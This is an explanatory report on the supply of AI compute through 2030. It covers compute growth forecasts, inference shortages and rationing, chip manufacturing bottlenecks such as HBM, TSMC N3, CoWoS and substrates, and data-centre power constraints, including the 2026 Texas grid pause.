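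AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027. Growth in the world's total compute would account for a factor of about 10, and the remaining factor of about 4 would have to come mostly from a larger share of that total. OpenAI's plans point to a slight slowdown. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 GW would mean its power grows 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times.

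Training compute was once growing too fast for the supply of GPUs to sustain, and its growth slowed. *AI and Compute*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended that earlier trend and found that it would soon require every GPU in every data centre for three years.

When leading companies can no longer raise their share of the world's AI compute, their own compute will grow only as fast as the total. A slowdown from 4x to 2.5x a year would be a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 OOMs a year. To avoid it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But it doesn't expect AI progress to stop if compute growth slows, because companies would still be adding chips, and better ones.

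### Serving users or training models

A company can also enlarge its biggest training run by moving chips from other work. At the speeds assumed above, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, which is 40 times what Grok 4 needed and more than the on-trend run for the end of 2027. But companies use most of their capacity for inference and experiments. Final training runs account for less than half of research spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as they do at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

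OpenAI used more than half of its compute for research in 2024, then split it about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Its total compute grew 4.5-fold over the year. If research's share had fallen from 70% to 50%, for example, research compute would have grown only 3.2-fold. Inference earns money now, which helps to pay for the next chips, while research earns money later, if at all. A company without enough chips for both has to choose between serving current customers and developing its next model.

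Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much inference the world could do. It assumed that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. It calculated how long the chips would need to read a request and write the answer, including the time spent moving data in and out of memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests.

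| Length of request | Length of answer | Capacity of all the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second |

The capacity column counts only output tokens, which are the tokens in the answers. Making requests 16 times longer cuts that capacity 40-fold, so whether there is a shortage depends heavily on how people use AI. The chips have ample capacity for ordinary questions, but agents that work through a large body of code have to keep far more text in memory. Epoch AI estimates that programmers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. At the longest request length, the high estimate is eight times what the chips could supply.

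Demand also appears to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity grew 3.4 times a year, while Google, and all providers together, processed about 10 times as many tokens each year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year. This is weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears, because companies did serve those tokens. Smaller models and more efficient software must have made up the difference so far, and lower prices probably created some of the new demand.

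Hardware for agents has since improved faster than the May estimate assumed. In November, Epoch AI reported 4.6-fold annual growth in agentic inference capacity, which combines 2.6-fold growth in raw compute with gains in how well chips run long tasks. If demand still grew 10-fold, it would outgrow supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9, which would delay a shortage but not prevent it.

AI companies were already rationing compute in 2026. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and gave them incentives to use its models at other times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record capital spending. AI Central's newsletter *Sold Out* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that in March Google told Meta it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. Meta then asked its employees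 to use fewer tokens. Google also tightened limits for Gemini subscribers.

These companies then rented chips from a competitor. According to AI Central, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or more than $11 per GPU per hour. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Such deals give the renter more compute without increasing the world's supply, and they leave the owner with fewer chips for its own models.

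The rationing is good evidence of a shortage at current prices, but it doesn't show that the shortage has held back training. Anthropic limited its customers' use, as a company would if it wanted to protect its research. Faster inference also helps training, because reinforcement learning depends on inference. A shortage before 2028 is more likely to make users pay more or wait longer for the best models, and to leave researchers running fewer experiments than they would like.

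### Could scaling continue to 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI published the most detailed forecast of how much the supply of AI compute could grow, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. If training compute quadruples every year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that size in late 2029.

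Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Supply available in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

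Latency also limits the size of a training run. A model has to finish one training step before it starts the next, and each step takes a minimum time because data must pass through the network's layers in order. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the model learns less from the extra text. A large enough run would therefore need too many steps to finish in time, however many chips the developer had. Epoch AI put this limit far above the 2030 target.

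Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 16,000 H100s, each of which needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, the use of 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

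To find out whether one company could get that much, the study projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from 3 GW to about 30 GW by 2030. It assumed that the largest company would control a third of this and could use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 GW.

The study deliberately used conservative figures for supply, and its figures for power now look too low. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and 12 GW in 2027 would be 40% of what the study projected for the entire country in 2030. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had reached about 1.1 GW by the summer of 2026, the low end of the study's range for a single campus in 2030.

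The estimate for chips has held up as well. In its central case, one training run would need 100 million H100-equivalents. If the world total grew 2.5 times a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would reach about 2 billion by the end of 2030, and the run would need 5% of it. Even if the total only doubled every year, the run would need 16%, which is within the study's estimate of the share one company could obtain, 10 to 40%.

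The forecast's main weakness is that it covers only what was technically feasible, and does not try to predict whether companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, based on how quickly Anthropic expanded. But five more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply the world's stock of compute by about 100. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps rising 30% a year, annual spending on chips would have to grow about 25-fold by 2030.

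## How are AI chips made, and where does production run short?

Nearly every stage of AI accelerator production was short of capacity in late 2026. The scarcest part was probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors, couldn't fill all its orders either. Output should still grow quickly in 2027. Some of that growth will come from factory capacity that used to make chips for phones, but little of that capacity may be left to convert by the end of the year.

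### From lithography machine to server

A processor starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on the wafer one layer at a time, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, as IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) notes. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

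ASML planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. It also planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. In October it said even these increases would not fully meet demand in either year. Chipmakers keep their old machines running, so the shortage limits how fast they can add capacity but doesn't reduce their current output.

TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Apple. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," an analyst said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Most new accelerators in 2026 used its 3-nanometre process, N3. The name refers to a generation of technology, not the size of any part. A finished factory building still needs most of a year before volume production can start. TSMC had completed its second Arizona factory by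 October 2026 and was installing the equipment, but expected production to start in the third quarter of 2027.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Each stack has several memory dies on top of one another, because the processor needs a great deal of data from very close by. SK hynix has almost half the market, according to figures from the bank Nomura in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Bernstein analysts estimated that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. If both estimates described the same quarter, Micron would have almost none of the market, so Nomura's figure is probably older.

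TSMC then joins the processor dies and the HBM in a process called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring. A lithography machine can expose about 860 square millimetres at once. TSMC already mass-produces packages with five times that area and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. One wafer has enough surface for at most 16 packages of the current size but only 5 of the largest, and the actual numbers are lower because rectangles fit poorly on a disc. As packages get bigger, packaging capacity therefore has to grow just to keep the number of accelerators constant. TSMC plans to control the cost by using rectangular panels.

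*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS, N3 and the newer 2-nanometre process (N2) were all still in short supply in September 2026. Other companies can do some of the packaging. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rivals are turning to outside assembly and testing firms, and Nvidia has since signed agreements with two of them, SPIL and Amkor.

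The finished package needs a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects its tiny contacts to the much more widely spaced contacts on an ordinary board. A handful of companies make substrates, including Unimicron, Ibiden and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. All of them build the layers with an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* (2026) puts Ajinomoto's reported share of the film market at 95% or more.

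Larger packages need larger substrates with more layers, so demand for film grows faster than the number of accelerators. A substrate with twice the area and one and a half times as many layers uses three times as much film. Substrates also need glass cloth that barely expands when heated. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two largest suppliers of high-end glass cloth, Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, were short of capacity and that the shortage was likely to last through 2027. *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026) forecasts pressure on substrate supply through 2028.

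Companies have already lost sales because of the substrate shortage. Intel told US regulators that it could not fully meet demand for data-centre processors because it lacked substrates, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. Intel expected the problem to continue through 2027 and has since committed more than $5 billion to secure supplies.

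The package and its substrate go onto a larger circuit board. Some board orders now take 30 months to arrive, and one leading maker of the copper-clad sheets used in boards has orders stretching to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* (2026). Much of this evidence comes from PC makers, who have to wait because AI customers pay more, so the delays for AI companies are probably shorter.

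Servers also need lasers to send data to each other as light through optical fibres. Several companies make these lasers, but a Broadcom product director said supply was still tight in 2026 (Jacobs, 2026, *Broadcom sounds the alarm*).

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the boards into servers, with little sign of a shortage. Nvidia says its largest customers had its new Vera Rubin systems in production within about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

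### From wafers to accelerators

A short calculation shows how these stages limit each other. The figures below are round assumptions, because manufacturers keep their yields, the share of dies that work, secret. Suppose an accelerator has two processor dies of 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks, each with 12 memory dies. The number of whole dies on a wafer is roughly

N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A),

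where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies cut off by the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives 88 − 24 = 64 processor dies. If two thirds of them work, the wafer yields about 43 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators.

Memory takes far more wafers than processors do. Each accelerator needs 8 × 12 = 96 memory dies. If a memory die measures 120 square millimetres, about 528 fit on a wafer. If 60% survive production and stacking, one wafer supplies about 3.3 accelerators. Each processor wafer therefore needs six or seven memory wafers.

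Now suppose that suppliers deliver the following in one month.

| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10,000 | two working dies | 213,000 accelerators |
| HBM | 1.2 million stacks | 8 stacks | 150,000 accelerators |
| CoWoS | 180,000 packages | 1 package | 180,000 accelerators |
| Substrates | 200,000 | 1 substrate | 200,000 accelerators |

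The industry can make only 150,000 accelerators because it runs out of HBM. Doubling the supply of processor wafers would only add unused processors.

One way around the shortage is to put fewer memory dies in each stack. The dies that make 1.2 million stacks of 12 can make 1.8 million stacks of 8, enough for 225,000 accelerators instead of 150,000. Packaging then limits output to 180,000, a gain of 20% rather than 50%.

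*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix told investors some of its customers were making this trade, lowering their stacks from 12 dies to 8 to build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM. It also cites rumours that Nvidia is one of them. With dies of the same capacity, each accelerator would have a third less memory. SK hynix says its next generation of dies will make up for much of the loss, because each die will hold more. Any remaining loss would matter most for AI agents on long tasks.

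### How the tightest point moved

In 2025, four chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic (processor wafers made with the newest processes). Packaging and memory therefore limited accelerator production the most. Processor wafers were much easier to get because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for a small part of the other 88%.

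That changed when most of the industry moved to the same process. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use N3 and arrived at about the same time. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 by doing some of the steps in other factories. Broadcom's product director, who had once thought of TSMC's capacity as effectively infinite, now called it the bottleneck of 2026.

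TSMC's own results broadly fit these estimates but can't confirm them, because TSMC does not report how much of its N3 output goes to AI. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI but also ordinary server processors and network chips, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phones brought in 21%. It also reports that revenue from high-performance computing grew 22% from the previous quarter and phone revenue 10%. N3 accounted for 33% of wafer revenue and N2 for 8%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

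The forecast that AI will take 86% of N3 in 2027 is plausible only if phone chips leave N3. At N3's current share of TSMC's wafer revenue, the remaining 14% would be less than 5% of that revenue, while phones alone bring in 21% of TSMC's total revenue. Many phone chips are moving to N2, where TSMC expects strong phone demand and plans to more than double capacity in 2027. So AI's rising share of N3 doesn't mean that phone makers have to give up all the chips they now get from N3, because some phone makers want a newer process anyway.

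By late 2026, memory had probably become the tightest point again. SK hynix said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, but that figure is weak evidence on its own, because buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. Early in the year, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had described an even larger gap, saying TSMC could meet only about a third of demand for its most advanced chips (Maruccia, *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*). The switch to lower memory stacks is better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to accept less memory in its best product unless HBM was limiting how many it could make.

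### Why memory is short

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with the current generation, HBM4. Each shift towards HBM therefore reduces the world's total supply of memory. If factories making 100 units of ordinary memory moved 30% of their wafers to HBM, they would make 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM, 20% less in total. At a ratio of four, the total would fall by 22.5%.

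AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory, so manufacturers can't switch all their production to HBM. Memory prices have risen sharply as a result. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, and 80% of that revenue was operating profit.

SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because advanced memory is hard to make and new factories take a long time to build. It has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the company's HBM and ordinary memory are "effectively sold out" through 2029 if orders still under discussion are included.

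SK hynix benefits if customers expect a shortage, since that helps it sell long contracts at high prices. But the contracts include deposits, which makes these orders harder to back out of than ordinary forecasts. The evidence for a shortage is good for 2027 and 2028 but much weaker for 2030, when several new factories should be running.

SK hynix expected its M15X factory to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and it plans to start production at a new site in Yongin and spend much more in 2027. To guard against a glut, it will put up new buildings early but open the cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where production happens, in phases and install equipment only as demand requires. This should let it respond faster than if it had to build from scratch, but announced factory space will not automatically become supply.

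New investment may also add less memory than it used to. SK hynix told investors that building more factories would not increase supply proportionally, because advanced products need more processing and finer circuits now bring smaller gains. It expected combined demand for ordinary memory and HBM to grow by around 25% in 2027, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60%.

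### Why TSMC expanded slowly

TSMC was cautious early in the AI boom. According to SemiAnalysis, its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years into the boom. In early 2026 it turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. By October, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported a capital budget of $60–64 billion for the year, and the company had about 20 factories under construction.

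TSMC's main fear was idle factories. It plans capacity from customers' annual forecasts, and orders for AI chips had been erratic. If AI spending collapsed, customers might be unable to pay for their orders, and TSMC could have unused production lines and shrinking profits, as it did after the pandemic boom in electronics.

By a simple calculation, TSMC should have built more capacity. Its gross margin is about 66%, so a wafer that sells for $100 costs about $34 to make. If TSMC had to spend all $34 on capacity before knowing whether the wafer would sell, it would still come out ahead on average as long as the chance of a sale was above 34%. On that basis, it should build capacity even for some demand that probably won't arrive.

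But the calculation assumes that TSMC loses every order it can't fill on time. Customers with no other supplier will often wait, so TSMC loses much less by building late. It also has to keep a factory busy for many years, not just during the peak of a boom. TSMC therefore has more reason to be cautious than its customers, who may lose their own customers while they wait.

TSMC has grown more confident since then. On its October call with investors, Wei said the company had sent teams to check the progress of American data centres and their power supply (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, transcript in Chinese). TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for N3. Wei also said he did not intend to leave business for competitors. But he remained cautious about 2027, because expensive components were hurting sales of consumer products.

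Long-term contracts also shift some of the risk from manufacturers to customers. Nvidia has said it may prepay suppliers or otherwise help them expand. Customers of Samsung Electro-Mechanics are helping pay for its new substrate lines in return for future supplies. If demand falls, the manufacturer will still have an unneeded factory, but the customer will have paid for part of it.

### What brings relief, and when

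The fastest way to ease the shortage is to divert wafers meant for phones to AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that diverting a quarter of the N3 wafers for phones would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, the TPUs would equal about 17% of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025.

Expensive memory has helped free those wafers by raising phone prices and reducing sales. But the processors made from diverted wafers need HBM, which is in short supply. If a Rubin GPU uses eight stacks of HBM, 700,000 more GPUs would need 5.6 million stacks. Diverting phone wafers therefore helps most when HBM supply grows at the same time.

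New factories will take longer. The table uses the dates TSMC gave in October, Korea JoongAng Daily's report on Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and, for Nittobo's plan, Li (2026), *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*.

| New capacity | Planned date |
|---|---|
| TSMC N3 factory in Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| TSMC N3 factory in Arizona | third quarter of 2027 |
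| Another TSMC N3 factory in Tainan | first half of 2028 |
| TSMC N3 factory in Japan | 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics substrate line in South Korea | September 2028 |
| Nittobo's glass cloth, 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity | fiscal 2029 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics substrate line in Vietnam | June 2030 |

Only the two factories at the top will start production in 2027, and Arizona will add very little to that year's supply of accelerators. A wafer takes roughly three months to process, and the chips then need packaging, testing and assembly. Chips from wafers that TSMC starts in Arizona in August 2027 might reach a data centre around the end of the year.

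Factory opening dates can also slip. Maruccia's sources said early in 2026 that the Japanese factory would open in 2027 and use the 2-nanometre process, but TSMC's October plan was for 3-nanometre production in 2028. Work in Arizona, however, is slightly ahead of schedule.

TSMC can add capacity more quickly at its existing sites. It is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to N3 and shifting work between processes. ASML sells upgrades that let machines already in a factory process more wafers. Its new model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, or up to 13% more from the same floor space. Total output will rise only if the factory's other equipment can keep up.

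Samsung and Intel could take some of TSMC's work, but probably not much of it in 2027. To move an N3 design to another manufacturer, a chip designer has to adapt it to a different process, make test chips and fix the faults. Intel plans to introduce its next major process, 14A, in 2028. TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but insists on running any shared plant itself.

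Intel may help sooner with packaging. Its EMIB technology competes with CoWoS, though Wei said CoWoS remains customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Another packaging supplier would ease the shortage of CoWoS but leave the demand for HBM and substrates unchanged. Intel doesn't have enough substrates for its own processors, so it is unlikely to have any to spare for other companies.

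Substrate makers are struggling to get film, glass cloth and production equipment, according to 聯合新聞網's *ABF 載板長期結構性供不應求 台廠搶先擴日廠 Ibiden 也加碼大擴產*. Nittobo's planned expansion is equivalent to about 38% a year. Unimicron aims to increase its capacity 2.5-fold in three years, or about 36% a year. ASML plans a 30% increase for 2027. Sales of AI compute are growing far faster, at 2.5-fold a year.

More computing power per wafer has to make up much of the difference. If AI's share of N3 rises from 60% to 86% in 2027 and TSMC's N3 capacity grows by 25%, AI will get 1.8 times as many wafers (86/60 × 1.25). Each wafer would then have to provide 40% more computing power for the total to grow 2.5-fold. Better designs and less precise arithmetic might deliver that, but diverting wafers can't help much after 2027, because taking the remaining 14% of N3 would increase AI's supply by only 16%.

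AI companies could do the same on N2, TSMC's newest process. Phone makers are among its early customers, and accelerators will eventually need it too. N2 would give chip designers another large pool of wafers to bid for, but they would be competing with Apple, one of TSMC's two dominant customers.

### What can still change in 2027

Suppliers have already settled much of their 2027 production. SK hynix has finished negotiating its HBM volumes and prices for the year. ASML can make about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027 and is now looking for ways to raise output in 2028. A company that decided in December 2026 to build a new wafer factory or substrate line would get no output from it in 2027.

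Nvidia buys supplies far in advance. By late October 2026, it had committed $390 billion to suppliers, including $203 billion for its next fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That fiscal year runs from late January 2027 to January 2028. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73%, so its production costs would be 27–28% of sales. At that rate, $203 billion of supplies would support about $740 billion of sales.

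Nvidia forecasts sales growth of 75% for the year. If its sales in the first quarter of the current year were no higher than in the second, that growth would bring annual sales to at most about $770 billion. Nvidia therefore seems to have ordered nearly all the parts it expects to need, though some will go into products it sells in 2028.

Large orders do not guarantee delivery, and Nvidia still says demand exceeds supply. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year, so its forecast of 75% growth in total sales implies a slowdown. Part of that growth will come from higher prices, which Nvidia plans to introduce in 2027 to cover rising costs.

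Output could still exceed the plans. Yields may improve faster than manufacturers expect, as they have for HBM4 at SK hynix, which has raised its target. Weak phone sales could free up more N3 wafers for AI chips within months, and customers can choose memory stacks with fewer layers for their next products. TSMC's new factory in Tainan will matter more in 2027 than the one in Arizona because it should start production several months earlier.

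Problems with yields or equipment could also reduce output, and a fault at one stage can leave capacity unused at all the others. In the example above, losing a tenth of the substrates wouldn't reduce output, because there would still be enough for 180,000 accelerators and the HBM only allows 150,000. But a loss of a tenth of the HBM would cut output by 15,000 accelerators a month, and neither TSMC nor the substrate makers could make up the difference.

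## Can the chips be housed, powered and paid for in time?

Companies can probably house, power and pay for most of the AI chips that manufacturers will deliver in 2027, though some data centres will open months late. Power is a growing obstacle, but chips were still scarce in late 2026. Funding for 2027 looks largely secure, but the build-out after that depends on AI revenue continuing to grow quickly.

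### What a gigawatt needs

A gigawatt is about 1% of the record electricity demand in Texas. In September 2025, the largest AI supercomputer known to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus, needed about 0.3 GW. Within a year, Amazon's site in New Carlisle had reached about 1.1 GW.

Electricity usually reaches such a site through a high-voltage line, and transformers lower the voltage in stages before it gets to the servers. Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system has to carry away nearly a gigawatt, often with liquid that runs past the processors. Batteries and generators supply power during interruptions. The developer also needs many electricians, pipefitters and builders. If the grid can't supply enough power, the developer can build a plant on the site, usually with gas turbines. Only a few manufacturers make large turbines and transformers, so developers have to order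 them well in advance.

A data centre can't open until its slowest part is ready. If the building takes 18 months and its power plant takes 30, the chips will sit idle for a year without electricity. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that a data centre for hundreds of thousands of GPUs typically takes one to two years to build, and one for more than a million takes one to three. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years, though Epoch expected AI developers to build them in two or three. Some companies build data centres much faster, such as xAI, which completed Colossus in 122 days.

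Developers can also open a large campus one building at a time, so the first chips can run while construction continues. This saves less time if they test a design in the first building before starting the others.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute, so companies can afford to pay extra to get it sooner. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, supplying a gigawatt for a year costs about $700 million. Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that a gigawatt of compute costs $10–15 billion a year in total. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that total by only 5–7%.

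A delay is far more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a gigawatt would bring in about $2 billion a month, so opening one month earlier would pay for almost three years of electricity. On-site gas can therefore make sense even where grid power is much cheaper, but the developer still has to be able to get a turbine and a permit.

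### Late buildings and the Texas pause

Late data centres were already affecting company accounts in 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects and finance leases between July and September, almost 10% less than it had forecast. 聯合新聞網 reports that some of the companies that rent GPU capacity to Microsoft were late in delivering it. Microsoft expects part of that capacity in the first half of 2027, a delay of a few months.

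Texas caused a larger disruption. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the main Texas grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. ERCOT stopped approving grid power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more and postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of how to connect large users.

*Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects had requested over 474 GW, about five times the state's record demand of 91 GW. Much of the requested capacity was speculative. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that most projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero. For a gigawatt, that is $50 million, less than two days of the revenue estimated above.

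In September, ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects, with 66.4 GW of demand, in its top tier. It put another 127.9 GW in a second tier and excluded 302.2 GW from the study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Even the top tier would raise Texas's record demand by almost three quarters if developers built all of it.

Abbott imposed a second pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed issuing them on 16 November, and some news stories wrongly reported that both pauses were over. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT has to file its findings by 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. If the grid pause ends that day, it will have lasted four and a half months.

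The delay will vary by site. A developer still pouring concrete in August may lose no time, while one with a finished building may lose all four and a half months. Some sites may also avoid the August order. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), ERCOT's approval may not be required for sites that generate all their own power or for those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside its grid. But on-site gas plants generally need environmental permits, so the September order probably blocked some of them for eight weeks.

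Officials outside Texas are also reconsidering data centres. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In June, federal regulators had ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use less power when demand peaks. Using less power at those times could help it connect sooner, because a grid has to be built for its busiest hours.

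### Has power replaced chips as the limit?

Chips, rather than power, still seemed to be the main limit in late 2026. If power were the main limit, unused chips would pile up and chipmakers would have trouble selling more. Instead, high-bandwidth memory was so scarce that some buyers accepted less of it per accelerator. Microsoft was spending about 75% of its capital budget on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, up from 50% a year earlier, which it would be unlikely to do if it had nowhere to put them.

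Chip production limits how much computing capacity the world can add, while power and buildings limit how soon it starts working, so both can matter at once. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, 25% less capacity would be running if the wait between sale and use were six months instead of three. But if the wait then stayed at six months, capacity could still grow as fast as before.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that energy will probably not stop AI scaling before 2030. Severe power shortages could still slow it. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI also found continued scaling feasible through 2030, though it expected power to run short before other inputs.

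Amodei's rough figures suggest that power is much more likely to slow AI's growth near the end of the decade than in 2027. He estimated that the industry was building 10–15 GW of compute in 2026 and that this would triple each year, to 30–40 GW in 2027, 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. The 2027 figure looks achievable, since the projects in ERCOT's top tier alone total nearly twice as much, though they may take years. The 2029 figure would require adding more than three times Texas's record demand in a single year.

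### Why bigger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in compute would slow soon, even if nothing went wrong. The first reason they give is that investors would have to spend at least a thousand times as much to build a thousand times more compute, without knowing what it would earn. GATE, an economic model of AI, implies that the best amount to invest today would be $25 trillion, but Edelman and Ho call that result dubious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

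Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time. After each increase, a company trains a model, releases it and sees what it earns before committing to the next. Larger increases also take longer because they require things that nobody has built yet. Edelman and Ho call the time between planning a model and releasing it the "lead time".

| Main constraint | One lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
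|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
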